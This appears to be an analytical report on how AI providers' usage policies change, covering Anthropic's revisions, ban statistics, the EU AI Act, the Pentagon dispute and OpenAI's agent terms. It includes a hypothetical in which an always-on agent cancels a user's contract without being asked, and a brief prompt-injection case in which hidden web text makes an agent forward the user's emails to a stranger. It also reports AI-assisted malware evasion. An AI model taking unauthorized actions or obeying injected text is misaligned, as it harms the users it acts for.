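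Anthropic said it had found several attempts to develop weapons guidance or control software with Claude, according to *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that summarizes a report in The Verge. The new wording is also about software, which makes this the closest match between an observed misuse and new wording in the policy's history.

Anthropic also removed a rule. From 2024, its high-risk list included automatically generating content and publishing it "for external consumption". A company that did this had to tell readers that AI was involved and have a qualified professional review the content. Rijo noticed that the category is missing from the 2026 list. Anthropic's rules no longer require a website that posts Claude's summaries of local weather data to have a professional review them, though the bans on disinformation and hidden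 sponsorship still apply.

The removal is a little surprising, because Anthropic had just reported misuse that included fabricated news sites. Anthropic may have learned that the harmful sites hid who was behind them, while many harmless sites also publish automatically. If so, it replaced a rule about how sites publish with a rule about deception, which is a sensible way to learn from experience. Alternatively, publishers may have complained about the review requirement, or nobody may have been following it. Anthropic described its changes to the high-risk rules as clarifications, which doesn't indicate which explanation is right and isn't an accurate description of dropping a category.

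### Do the dates fit?

In both cases the threat report came before the policy change. The report Anthropic cited for the 2025 section is dated March 2025. The company announced the section on August 15 and applied it from September 15. For the 2026 changes, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) appeared on September 10, and the new policy followed on October 8.

The second interval is only 28 days. Anthropic was probably already rewriting its 17-page policy before September 11, so people were presumably drafting the policy and the report at the same time. This overlap is compatible with the providers' account, since the misuse dates from December 2025 to August 2026 and Anthropic's staff knew about it before the public did. But it weakens the test, because Anthropic controls both publication dates, and a company that had decided on a rule for other reasons could also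 publish the supporting cases first.

Misuse that did not lead to a new rule is more informative. Cyber operations fill 37 pages of Anthropic's September report, about twice as many as conventional weapons, according to the report's contents list. In one case, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 organizations that the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including government ministries and embassies.

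Yet Anthropic does not list cyber operations among the areas where it says new misuse shaped the 2026 policy, probably because the existing rules were already adequate. The 2023 rules already prohibited the group's malware, and the 2025 section covered hacking in detail two months before Anthropic reported on a largely autonomous espionage campaign in November 2025. Observed misuse seems to change the text mainly where an offender or a customer's lawyer could plausibly have claimed that the old wording didn't apply.

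More precise wording can't have been meant to deter the spies. In another case in the same report, criminals who hadn't accepted any terms stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

### Suspicion and the number of bans

Anthropic has also changed what it needs to know before it acts against a user. Under the 2023 policy it had to "discover" a violation, and under the 2024 and 2025 versions it had to "learn" of one. Since November 2026, it has only had to "suspect that you may have violated" the policy. Rijo points out that the new version also adds two milder penalties, a limit on use and a warning, though the 2023 version also had a warning.

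The change affects consumers less than it seems to, because their contract already let Anthropic cut off anyone it believed to be in breach. But the new wording helps Anthropic in a dispute. Under the old wording, a user who had done nothing wrong could argue that Anthropic had not learned of a violation, because none had occurred. That argument is much weaker now that Anthropic needs only a suspicion. The drafting account explains this change better than the providers' account does.

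The old wording may also no longer suit the scale of enforcement. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and its later updates cover the two halves of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2026). For the first half of 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported 11.4 million bans, of which only 42,000 were reversed on appeal, relaying figures that Anthropic published on July 23 (*离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案*, 2026).

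| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, to about 63,000 a day. At that rate, software must be making most of the decisions, and its detections are closer to suspicions than to knowledge. Anthropic was banning people in these numbers months before it changed the wording, so it seems to have updated the policy to match its existing practice.

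About 96% of the banned accounts never appealed, and many of them may have been throwaway accounts whose owners opened another. The low success rate of appeals therefore can't support 新智元's conclusion that Anthropic would rather ban large numbers of innocent people than miss one offender. The success rate roughly tripled while the share of banned accounts that appealed stayed at about 3.5%. Either the systems were catching more people who had done nothing wrong, or the reviewers had become more generous.

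The table counts bans rather than instances of misuse. The two 2025 updates describe bans for breaking the usage policy. By January 2026, the description also covered breaches of the consumer and commercial contracts and the supported-countries policy, so part of the later increase may come from counting more kinds of violation. The totals also don't show which rule each account broke, so an outsider can't tell whether attempts to build weapons software rose before Anthropic wrote a rule about it.

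Better detection can also make misuse appear to increase. Anthropic sent 613 pieces of content to the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. For the first period, it described recognizing known images by their digital fingerprints, and for the second it also listed classifiers, which can flag material nobody has catalogued. Some of the increase, perhaps most of it, must come from the classifiers.

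### OpenAI since 2023

OpenAI's changelog is so terse that outsiders' descriptions from different dates are useful. Klyman's description covers April 2024, when OpenAI's policy named 46 prohibited uses. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy as of November 2025.

The best-documented change concerns military use. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a line that prohibited "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier. It kept its ban on weapons, which Klyman found still in place in April. By November 2025, OpenAI's rules allowed use for national security or intelligence purposes only if the company had reviewed and approved it.

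OpenAI's general explanation that it updates its policies as it learns doesn't fit its removal of the military prohibition very well. Nothing suggests that OpenAI discovered in late 2023 that soldiers were using ChatGPT harmlessly. More likely, it had found a group of customers it wanted. The prohibition was therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI believed about military risk, since the company could drop it without any obvious change in the risk.

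Sexual content followed a similar path. Klyman quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which gives "inappropriate erotic content" as an example of material that violates the usage policies. Davidson and colleagues found rules specifically on sexually explicit content at Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google in November 2025, but not at OpenAI, although OpenAI had extensive rules protecting minors. OpenAI's November 2026 revision restricts training rival models, but Klyman's counts imply that in 2024 OpenAI already prohibited using its models to build a competing service.

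### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman's study is now mostly of historical interest, but it is the best record of what the industry prohibited before most providers sold agents. Klyman looked for binding restrictions in each developer's terms of service, then in the license of its best-known model, then in any document that these referred to. Klyman went through every policy line by line to build a common list of prohibited uses, then read all the policies again and marked which of those uses each one named in nearly identical language. The resulting grid covers 30 developers and 127 prohibited uses.

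Misinformation and harassment were the most common subjects, each in 26 of the 30 policies. Privacy, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Fewer developers restricted political content (nine), medical advice (eight), weapons (seven) or surveillance (seven). Some lists were very short, such as the six prohibited uses named by the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models.

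More developers prohibited misinformation by name than child sexual abuse material, which led Klyman to suggest that some were responding more to political and reputational risk than to harm. That is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it seems. All 30 policies prohibited illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse material almost everywhere. Most misinformation is legal, so a developer that wanted to ban it had to name it.

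Copying is another reason to doubt that the lists reflected experience. Developers that release their model's weights (the files that anyone can download and run) often reuse a standard license and its restrictions. BigCode, BigScience and Databricks agreed with one another on more than 90% of the grid. Developers that release weights usually can't see what people do with a downloaded model, yet they named 24.5 prohibited uses on average, compared with 20 for developers that kept their models closed. Klyman notes that a long list has little downside if nobody can enforce it.

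That agreement rate also counts uses that neither policy mentions. Two developers that each banned ten uses, with none in common, would still agree on 107 of the 127, or 84%. The similarity between developers with short lists is therefore weak evidence of copying, and Anthropic's agreement with the other developers is low partly because it has the longest list.

Klyman found little information about enforcement. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Klyman thought some firms might publish such policies as public relations, since a rule costs nothing if the company doesn't invest in enforcing it. That has become harder to believe of Anthropic, because it issued 11.4 million bans in six months and enforcement on that scale costs money.

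### Five providers in late 2025

Davidson and colleagues compared the usage policies of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok. They started with Anthropic's policy because it was the most comprehensive. They listed each clause, checked whether the other policies had an equivalent, and added rules that Anthropic's lacked. They grouped the rules under 15 headings. Anthropic had rules under all 15, OpenAI under 13, Google under 10, DeepSeek under 8 and xAI under 7.

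Since the headings came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies, it is no surprise that those two did best. The differences in detail are probably more reliable than the scores:

- **Google** had only a few specific clauses under each heading. Davidson and colleagues also had trouble working out which of its several policies applied to Gemini.
- **DeepSeek** kept a loosely organized list and was the only one of the five without special requirements for high-stakes uses. In 2024 Klyman had found that its terms banned subverting state power and damaging the honor of the state, wording taken from Chinese regulatory guidance.
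- **xAI** dealt with high-stakes decisions in a single clause and had no specific rule on bullying, suicide or eating disorders. It put more emphasis than the others on who owns the content.

These companies sell broadly similar chatbots to a similar public, so they probably see similar abuse. If observed misuse mainly determined the length of a policy, the five policies should have looked more alike. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a section on weapons, for instance, though people have probably asked Gemini and Grok about bombs too. The other three companies could rely on their general bans on illegal activity, so a short policy may only mean that a company prefers general rules.

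Misuse at one company may affect another's rules. From late December 2025, people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs, producing at least 20,000 sexualized images within about two weeks. xAI's child safety rules covered the images of children, but Davidson and colleagues found no specific rule at xAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek against intimate images of adults made without their consent. Anthropic's current policy has such a rule, which also covers tools for making these images. The scandal at xAI and the laws against such images could each explain the rule, even if nobody had misused Claude in this way.

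Providers can also observe how people use a product without changing the contract. Davidson and colleagues quote OpenAI's terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Many of them must have been asking what was wrong with them. OpenAI responded to this use by launching ChatGPT Health that same month.

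Davidson and colleagues also say that terms typically become stricter over time, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's histories are more mixed. Both have loosened rules that hindered customers, while adding detail to rules about conduct that few paying customers would defend.

### Who chooses the cases

A skeptic can object to this evidence because Anthropic decides which misuse to investigate, which cases to publish and which rules to write. If it wants to look vigilant, or to persuade governments that certain dangers are serious, it can publish a report and a matching rule. The match would then show only that the same motive produced both.

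Some features of the September 2026 report support the objection. Anthropic states that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Parts of the selection also suit Anthropic. It found no misuse of its newest and most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit copying, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers. The chapter on cyber operations mentions the two models' safeguards. Illicit copying has its own chapter, alongside those on biological weapons research and state surveillance. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) noted that Anthropic named the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are its competitors.

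Outsiders can check a little of the report. The Russian group took over hotel WiFi systems to reach guests, and Microsoft published its own findings on that method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic did. So the attacks were real, though this doesn't establish how much Claude contributed to them. But Microsoft's findings concern cyber operations, which Anthropic doesn't count among the misuse that shaped the new policy. For the weapons software, the public has to rely mainly on Anthropic's account.

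The objection is also weaker than it seems, because a company can publicize misuse for selfish reasons and still have observed it. Anthropic says it shared its findings in these cases with the authorities and other companies, so inventing a network of propaganda sites would be a strange risk to take. The bigger worry is that Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, so its threat reports can show that a kind of misuse exists, but not how common it is or whether Anthropic worries about it more than about things it left out.

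In the filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and warned that tighter enforcement could slow its growth (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026). A company that only wanted to look vigilant would have little reason to volunteer this. However, the estimate covers every kind of rule-breaking, and unauthorized resellers may well account for more of the money than propagandists or weapons developers do.

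## Clauses explained by law, competition or customers

A very specific clause does not necessarily reflect misuse the provider has seen. For example, Anthropic forbids users to infer from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, whether someone belongs to a trade union. The wording comes from a European law, and Anthropic probably hadn't caught a user trying this. Several other rules in the policy have similarly plain origins.

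### Wording taken from the AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI regardless of the precautions a company takes. The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Inhumain's *EU AI Act*.

Anthropic's 2023 policy already banned social scoring, facial recognition and predictive policing, all of which the EU AI Act also restricts. In June 2024 Anthropic added four rules with close counterparts in Article 5 of the Act, covering emotion recognition, biometric categorization, subliminal or manipulative techniques, and exploiting people because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The table compares the current versions of three rules with the law. It uses the text in *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* and, for social scoring, a summary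 by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *Prohibited AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2025).

| Subject | Anthropic's current policy | Article 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | No systems that infer a person's emotions, "except for medical or safety reasons" | The same ban and exception, but only in workplaces and education | Anthropic's rule is wider |
| Biometric categorization | No inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, or sexual matters | The same list in the same order | Almost none |
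| Social scoring | No rating people on trustworthiness or social behavior "without notification or their consent" | No scoring that leads to unjustified bad treatment, or to bad treatment unrelated to the original data | Each is wider in one respect |

Anthropic's rule on biometric categorization matches the EU's AI Act too closely to be a coincidence. The EU's data protection law has a similar list, but in a different order, so the AI Act is almost certainly the source. The European Parliament approved the Act's text in March 2024, and Anthropic's rules took effect on June 6. The EU's Official Journal didn't publish the Act until July 12, which is the date on *Article 5*. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*, which summarized the rewrite, also announced that Claude.ai was now available in the EU, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to read the Act that spring.

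The emotion rule later moved closer to the law. In June 2024 Anthropic banned systems that infer "people's emotions", with no exceptions. The current version uses the Act's phrase "emotions of a natural person" and includes its exception. But Anthropic didn't copy the Act's limit to workplaces and education, so a shop that used Claude to read customers' moods from camera footage would break Anthropic's rule but probably not Article 5. Read literally, the rule would even stop a company from having Claude sort emails by how angry they sound, an ordinary use of a language model that Anthropic presumably doesn't mean to ban.

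Anthropic's social scoring rule may come from an earlier draft of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have stopped public authorities from rating people's "trustworthiness". The final article dropped that word, but Anthropic still uses it. Anthropic has since allowed scoring with notice or consent, an exception the Act does not make. A landlord who told tenants he was scoring their social media posts, then ignored repair requests from the low scorers, might satisfy Anthropic's clause and still break European law. Anthropic's general ban on illegal uses would still cover him.

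A provider that sells in Europe has reason to include these rules whether or not it expects anyone to break them, so they are weak evidence of what it has observed. Where Anthropic goes further than the law, it might be acting on its own worries, or it might equally find it convenient to have one short rule for every country.

It can also be hard to tell whether a clause responds to law or to observed misuse, as with Anthropic's rule on intimate images made without consent. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices and Compliance Guide 2026*, the EU's new ban on AI-generated images of this kind applies from December 2, 2026. That is 20 days after Anthropic's current policy took effect, and the Grok scandal probably contributed to both the ban and Anthropic's rule.

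### Rules that protect the business

Anthropic forbids anyone to train an AI model on Claude's outputs without its permission. Its main worry is distillation, the illicit copying described in its September 2026 threat report, in which someone trains a model on a very large number of questions and Claude's answers to them. The copy is usually weaker than the original but much cheaper than developing a comparable model from scratch. Anthropic bears the loss because it paid for the research and then has to compete with the copy.

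The ban applies to any "AI model" trained on Claude's outputs, including harmless ones and those that don't compete with Claude. A clinic that had Claude sort 10,000 old letters by subject would need permission to train a small program on the results. Anthropic could reasonably argue that the ban also protects the public, since a copy may have Claude's abilities without its safeguards, but that wouldn't explain why the ban covers harmless models.

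Anthropic's ban on training models on its outputs dates from 2023, before the company had published any case of copying. Early versions also covered "prompts", which, read literally, barred users from training a model on questions they had written themselves. The current version covers only outputs, which looks like a lawyer's correction.

Anthropic's current policy also bans reselling Claude or passing on access "through unauthorized means", a rule that neither the 2023 nor the June 2024 version contained. The rule names services that "route requests through consumer subscriptions" and services that misrepresent which software is connecting. These details are easier to understand given a dispute over prices.

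Anthropic charges individuals a flat monthly fee for Claude and charges developers for what they use through the API. Heavy users get much more for their money from a subscription. AI Hackers' *Anthropic ToS changes 2025* compares a $200 subscription with $1,000 or more for the same use through the API. A flat fee works as long as most subscribers use Claude for only part of the day, but an outside agent connected to a subscription can run all night.

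In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside tools that used subscriptions in this way. At about the same time, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands and manages tasks for its user, was becoming popular. It had launched in November 2025 as Clawdbot and changed its name twice after a trademark complaint from Anthropic. On February 18, 2026, Anthropic clarified that subscription logins were for its own products and that developers of other tools were supposed to use the API, as The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* describes.

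The AI Report describes the clarification as an update to the consumer terms. But Anthropic's consumer contract has an effective date of October 8, 2025, so the clarification was probably in supporting documentation. If so, many subscribers learned what their contract allowed from a page they were never asked to accept.

Anthropic's distinction follows the price of access and has little to do with how dangerous the agent is. OpenClaw had security problems, and an agent with access to someone's files can do a lot of damage. Those risks could explain a restriction, but they were the same when the user paid through the API, which Anthropic still allowed.

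The resale ban protects others besides Anthropic. A reseller can read its customers' prompts or secretly give them a cheaper model. It can also give access to people Anthropic has banned, and hundreds of users behind one account are hard to monitor. Still, most of the money at stake is Anthropic's, so the usage policy's stated aim of preventing "real-world harm" doesn't fully explain this clause.

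### How the election rules became narrower

Anthropic began with very broad rules on politics. The 2023 policy prohibited businesses from using Claude for targeted campaigns, political advocacy or lobbying. The June 2024 version extended the ban to everyone and prohibited promoting any candidate, party, "issue or position". Read literally, it prohibited a retired teacher from asking Claude to help her write to a senator about a pension bill. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), published four weeks before the presidential election, repeated the ban on campaigning and lobbying.

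After users complained, the 2025 version allowed ordinary political writing but kept a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Rijo points out that this ban disappeared in November 2026. A campaign can now have Claude write each voter a letter about the issue they care about, provided the campaign obtained the data lawfully and is honest about who sent the letters.

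The remaining rules mostly concern deception and disruption. Anthropic bans automated calls that hide their artificial origin, fabricated statements from real candidates, false information about voting, and attempts to intimidate people out of taking part. It also changed the section's title from "Do Not Create Political Campaigns or Interfere in Elections", used in June 2024, to "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes".

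News reports differed on whether the 2026 change tightened or loosened Anthropic's election policy. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reported that Anthropic was tightening the policy ahead of the midterms. Rijo's account of the dropped targeting ban suggests the policy was loosened, which is true for honest campaigns. The new policy took effect on November 12, after the midterms on November 3.

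Anthropic said it had refined its political restrictions in every version and was now "refocusing" them. It also had some evidence that abuse was rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and requests that violated the election rules made up about 0.002%. If that share applies to the whole sample, it amounts to roughly five conversations, too few for a precise estimate. A consultancy targeting voters would also be more likely to use the API than the consumer app. Still, Anthropic had banned political content because of "unknown risks" and now knew a bit more about them, so loosening the rules was reasonable.

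A less flattering explanation for the change is that campaigns, lobbyists and advocacy groups have money to spend, and a provider that turns them away loses them to its rivals. Anthropic was also in court against the US government for most of 2026, so it may not have wanted to be accused of deciding who could campaign. Law is unlikely to have caused the change, since an EU regulation that took effect in October 2025 restricts the use of personal data to target political advertising, which would have been a reason to keep the ban.

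### The dispute with the Defense Department

The court case concerned two restrictions that Anthropic refused to give up, its contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept both bans.

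In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and on March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation also restricts defense contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

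Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even where the law permitted the use. Its rivals accepted terms closer to what the department wanted. xAI reportedly accepted the department's standard in February, and at the end of that month OpenAI announced an agreement that allowed all lawful uses. The agreement included language on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance but tied much of it to existing law and department policy.

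The department had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, holding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The court did not decide whether Anthropic's restrictions were wise. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

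The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Keeping a clause at this price should be stronger evidence that a provider believes a use is dangerous than publishing the clause, for the same reason that a warranty is stronger evidence than an advertisement. In an invented example, a provider that thinks a use is dangerous publishes a ban with probability 0.9, and one that doesn't think so publishes it with probability 0.6. Finding the ban raises a reader's estimate that the provider is worried from 50% to 60%. A customer with $200 million then asks the provider to drop the ban. If a worried provider refuses with probability 0.5 and an unworried one with probability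 0.1, a refusal raises the estimate from 60% to about 88%.

But an unworried provider could have other reasons to refuse. Anthropic recruits researchers and sells to businesses partly on its reputation for caution, which giving way in public would have damaged. If such motives raise the probability that an unworried provider would refuse from 0.1 to 0.3, the refusal raises the estimate only to about 71%. The cost is also evidence only to the extent that Anthropic expected it. By February 26 it knew it could lose the contract, but it may not have foreseen months of litigation. Its persistence since then is weaker evidence, because backing down after a public refusal would be embarrassing.

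The two restrictions also reflect different beliefs. Amodei argued at the time that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which is a concern about how Claude might fail. The objection to mass surveillance would be just as strong, and perhaps stronger, if Claude worked perfectly. Anthropic's willingness to lose business over surveillance therefore shows what it thinks people should not do with its model, but not what faults the model has.

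Anthropic's public policy bans software for weapons, battlefield management and much else that armed forces do, but it lets the company write different restrictions for some government customers. In the negotiations, Anthropic was willing to relax its terms for the Pentagon, but not these two restrictions. Outsiders could not have told from the public policy alone which prohibitions Anthropic would bargain over.

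### The ban on cruelty to models

The strangest addition in November 2026 was Anthropic's ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". It comes last in a list that otherwise protects people and animals, after rules on self-harm, eating disorders and harassment.

Anthropic's ban on cruelty to Claude applies only in extreme cases, where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to the company's explanation quoted in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026). Swearing at Claude because it broke a program is allowed, and so are dark fiction and research. Claude can enforce the ban by ending the conversation. Anthropic first gave this ability to two models in August 2025 as part of "exploratory work on potential model welfare". Claude is supposed to use it only after refusing and redirecting have failed,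 and not when the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others.

Law, competition and customer demand explain the other clauses, but not the rule against mistreating Claude. No known law requires the rule, and Claude can't sue anyone. Rivals gain nothing when a user insults Claude. Some customers might prefer to pay a company that treats its models kindly, but many are unlikely to have asked for a contractual ban.

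Anthropic's own reason is uncertainty about whether its models have moral status, meaning that their treatment matters for their own sake. The company has said it is highly uncertain about this, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that it is examining whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. Goa notes that Kyle Fish, a researcher at the company, in 2025 put the chance that Claude was conscious at 15%. Anthropic also published Claude Opus 4.6's own estimate of 15–20% in the model's system card, though this is poor evidence of consciousness because training shapes what a model writes about itself.

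Someone could support Anthropic's ban on sadistic conversations with Claude without believing that Claude suffers. If there is a small chance that it does, and these conversations have no value to anyone but the sadist, then banning them does little harm and might prevent suffering. Lawyers add disclaimers for similar reasons. Since even a 1% chance might justify a single line of text, we can't infer from the clause how likely Anthropic thinks it is that Claude suffers.

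Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (October 2026). He later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026). He worries that models taught in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This is a stronger objection to how Anthropic trains Claude than to the clause against cruelty, which binds users. But the two are connected, because a model trained on text about itself may well learn that the clause exists.

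Publicity is another possible motive, because a company that expresses concern about its product's feelings also implies that the product is remarkable. Сизов (2026) points out in *Anthropic змінює політику використання, щоб заборонити втручання у вибори* that the change came after Anthropic had approached well-known religious scholars, in some cases to persuade them that Claude might be conscious or have a soul. He also thought the cruelty ban was attracting more attention than the rules on elections, weapons software and surveillance announced with it.

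Anthropic didn't promote the ban much. It mentioned abusive behavior last in its summary of the changes, and The Verge was the first to draw attention to it. This is only slight evidence against a publicity motive, because a company with an experienced press office could have guessed that someone would publicize the ban. Evidence of what the rule costs Anthropic, such as how many paying customers it has warned or banned, would be more useful. Anthropic hasn't published those numbers or figures on how often Claude ends a conversation.

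## How clauses on agents change as products gain autonomy

Providers usually have several reasons for revising their rules, and outsiders can rarely separate them. This is a little easier with agents, because launches have dates and a new agent can do things the previous one couldn't. Readers can check whether the wording changed when the product did and whether it addressed the new capabilities. A provider that writes rules from experience should add clauses for new kinds of agents, while one whose original terms were broad enough shouldn't need to.

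### OpenAI's 2025 rules for ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on websites at the user's request. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, a guidance page dated July 17, mostly restates rules that would suit a chatbot. Users may not run scams, harass people, break the law or hide the role of AI.

Three limits were more specific. Users had to be at least 18. They were not allowed to automate "stock trading or other investment transactions", or to make automated decisions without human involvement in eleven sensitive areas, including policing, credit, housing, employment and insurance. The high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act include most of these areas as well as safety components, which the page also mentions, so the law probably explains part of the list.

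The investment limit is harder to interpret. OpenAI introduces it as an example of using the agent for regulated activities "without following applicable laws and rules", which could mean that lawful automated trading is allowed. But the limit states no exception for lawful trading, so a careful user would treat it as a ban.

All of this guidance concerns what a user intends to do. It doesn't cover an agent that misreads its instructions, or specify who is responsible for the result. OpenAI left that to its contracts, which users have already accepted, according to the page.

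### When the dots clause appeared

Dots, which OpenAI launched on September 29, 2026, need much less from the user. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot works in a browser on a separate cloud machine and that users can link it to over 4,000 apps. In one demonstration, a dot detected that its user was working through dinner, checked the calendar and, without being asked, suggested two food deliveries with prices.

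OpenAI added a section on dots to its Service terms around the time of the launch. The change log in ConductAtlas' *GPT Builder Sole Responsibility For Content* lists the new duties under September 30, the day after. ConductAtlas checks pages at most once a day, so OpenAI may have posted the text on launch day.

The public didn't have dots yet, which rules out the version of the providers' account in which OpenAI wrote the section in response to public use. OpenAI must have relied on its own tests, on more than a year of experience with ChatGPT agent, or on lawyers' guesses about what could go wrong.

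The log also suggests that OpenAI writes a section when it releases a new product, whether or not the product is dangerous. The September revision added terms for signing in to other companies' products with a ChatGPT account, a feature that OpenAI released on the same day as dots. A revision in June added terms for OpenAI Academy, a free learning site, and one in October added terms for a tool that makes synthetic voices.

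But at least one important agent arrived without a section of its own. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which gathers material from a user's apps and files to make documents, spreadsheets and presentations, as Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026) reported. It can spend hours on a single assignment. ConductAtlas lists no change to the Service terms between June 13 and September 30, so ChatGPT Work apparently ran for almost twelve weeks under the old wording. (The log isn't perfect. On November 17 it still gave the October 17 version as current, although OpenAI had dated a newer one November 13. It could have missed a revision in July too.)

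If the gap is real, OpenAI didn't change its terms for an agent that worked for hours, but did for one that worked without being asked. The older wording offers a plausible reason. For connected apps, OpenAI makes users "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps". That roughly fits ChatGPT Work, where the user hands over an assignment, but it fits an always-on agent badly because the user may have taken no action.

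The dots section makes users responsible for "actions they take", where "they" refers to the dots. This change of subject prevents a user from avoiding responsibility by arguing that the agent did it. The section also drops the word "solely", which could help a user dispute liability, though the omission may be accidental. It also covers "related agentic features", which presumably brings in ChatGPT Work after the fact.

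Competition may have affected the launch date more than the text. Keverenge notes that Meta had released Muse, an agent also meant to act across people's apps, only weeks before. A company rushing to match a rival would still want a contract in place at launch, so we can infer little about how worried OpenAI was from how quickly the clause appeared.

### Responsibility for what a dot does

Section 14 of the Service terms covers dots. In its first part, OpenAI justifies making users responsible for what a dot does by saying that they decide "what access, authority, and instructions" to give it. This reasoning is half right. Users choose which accounts to connect, but they don't train the model, and they often don't choose when an always-on agent acts.

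Suppose a user connects a dot to her email and her broadband account and asks it to watch for savings. It finds a cheaper deal and cancels her existing contract early, which costs her $150. She gave it access but never asked it to cancel anything, so this is an unauthorized model action. The sentence on responsibility covers "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". She can argue that a cancellation she didn't want wasn't on her behalf, but only if that phrase applies to the actions as well as the content.

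A similar problem arises in the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others. An agent's acts generally bind the person they work for if that person authorized the acts or gave others reason to believe they were authorized. An AI system isn't an agent in this legal sense, but OpenAI's use of the word "authority" suggests the comparison. A user could argue that giving a system access to an account doesn't give it authority to close the account.

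Prompt injection is an even harder case. If hidden text on a web page makes a dot forward the user's emails to a stranger, it would be odd to say the dot was acting for the user. Section 14 doesn't mention prompt injection, although OpenAI knows about this risk and labels some other features "Elevated Risk" partly because of it. OpenAI probably prefers a short clause that makes the user responsible for everything to a longer one that raises the question of whom the dot was acting for.

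### Oversight suited to the task

The second part of section 14, which has no counterpart in the rules for connected apps, requires users to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". OpenAI says this includes giving clear instructions, setting appropriate limits, and reviewing what the dot does and sends.

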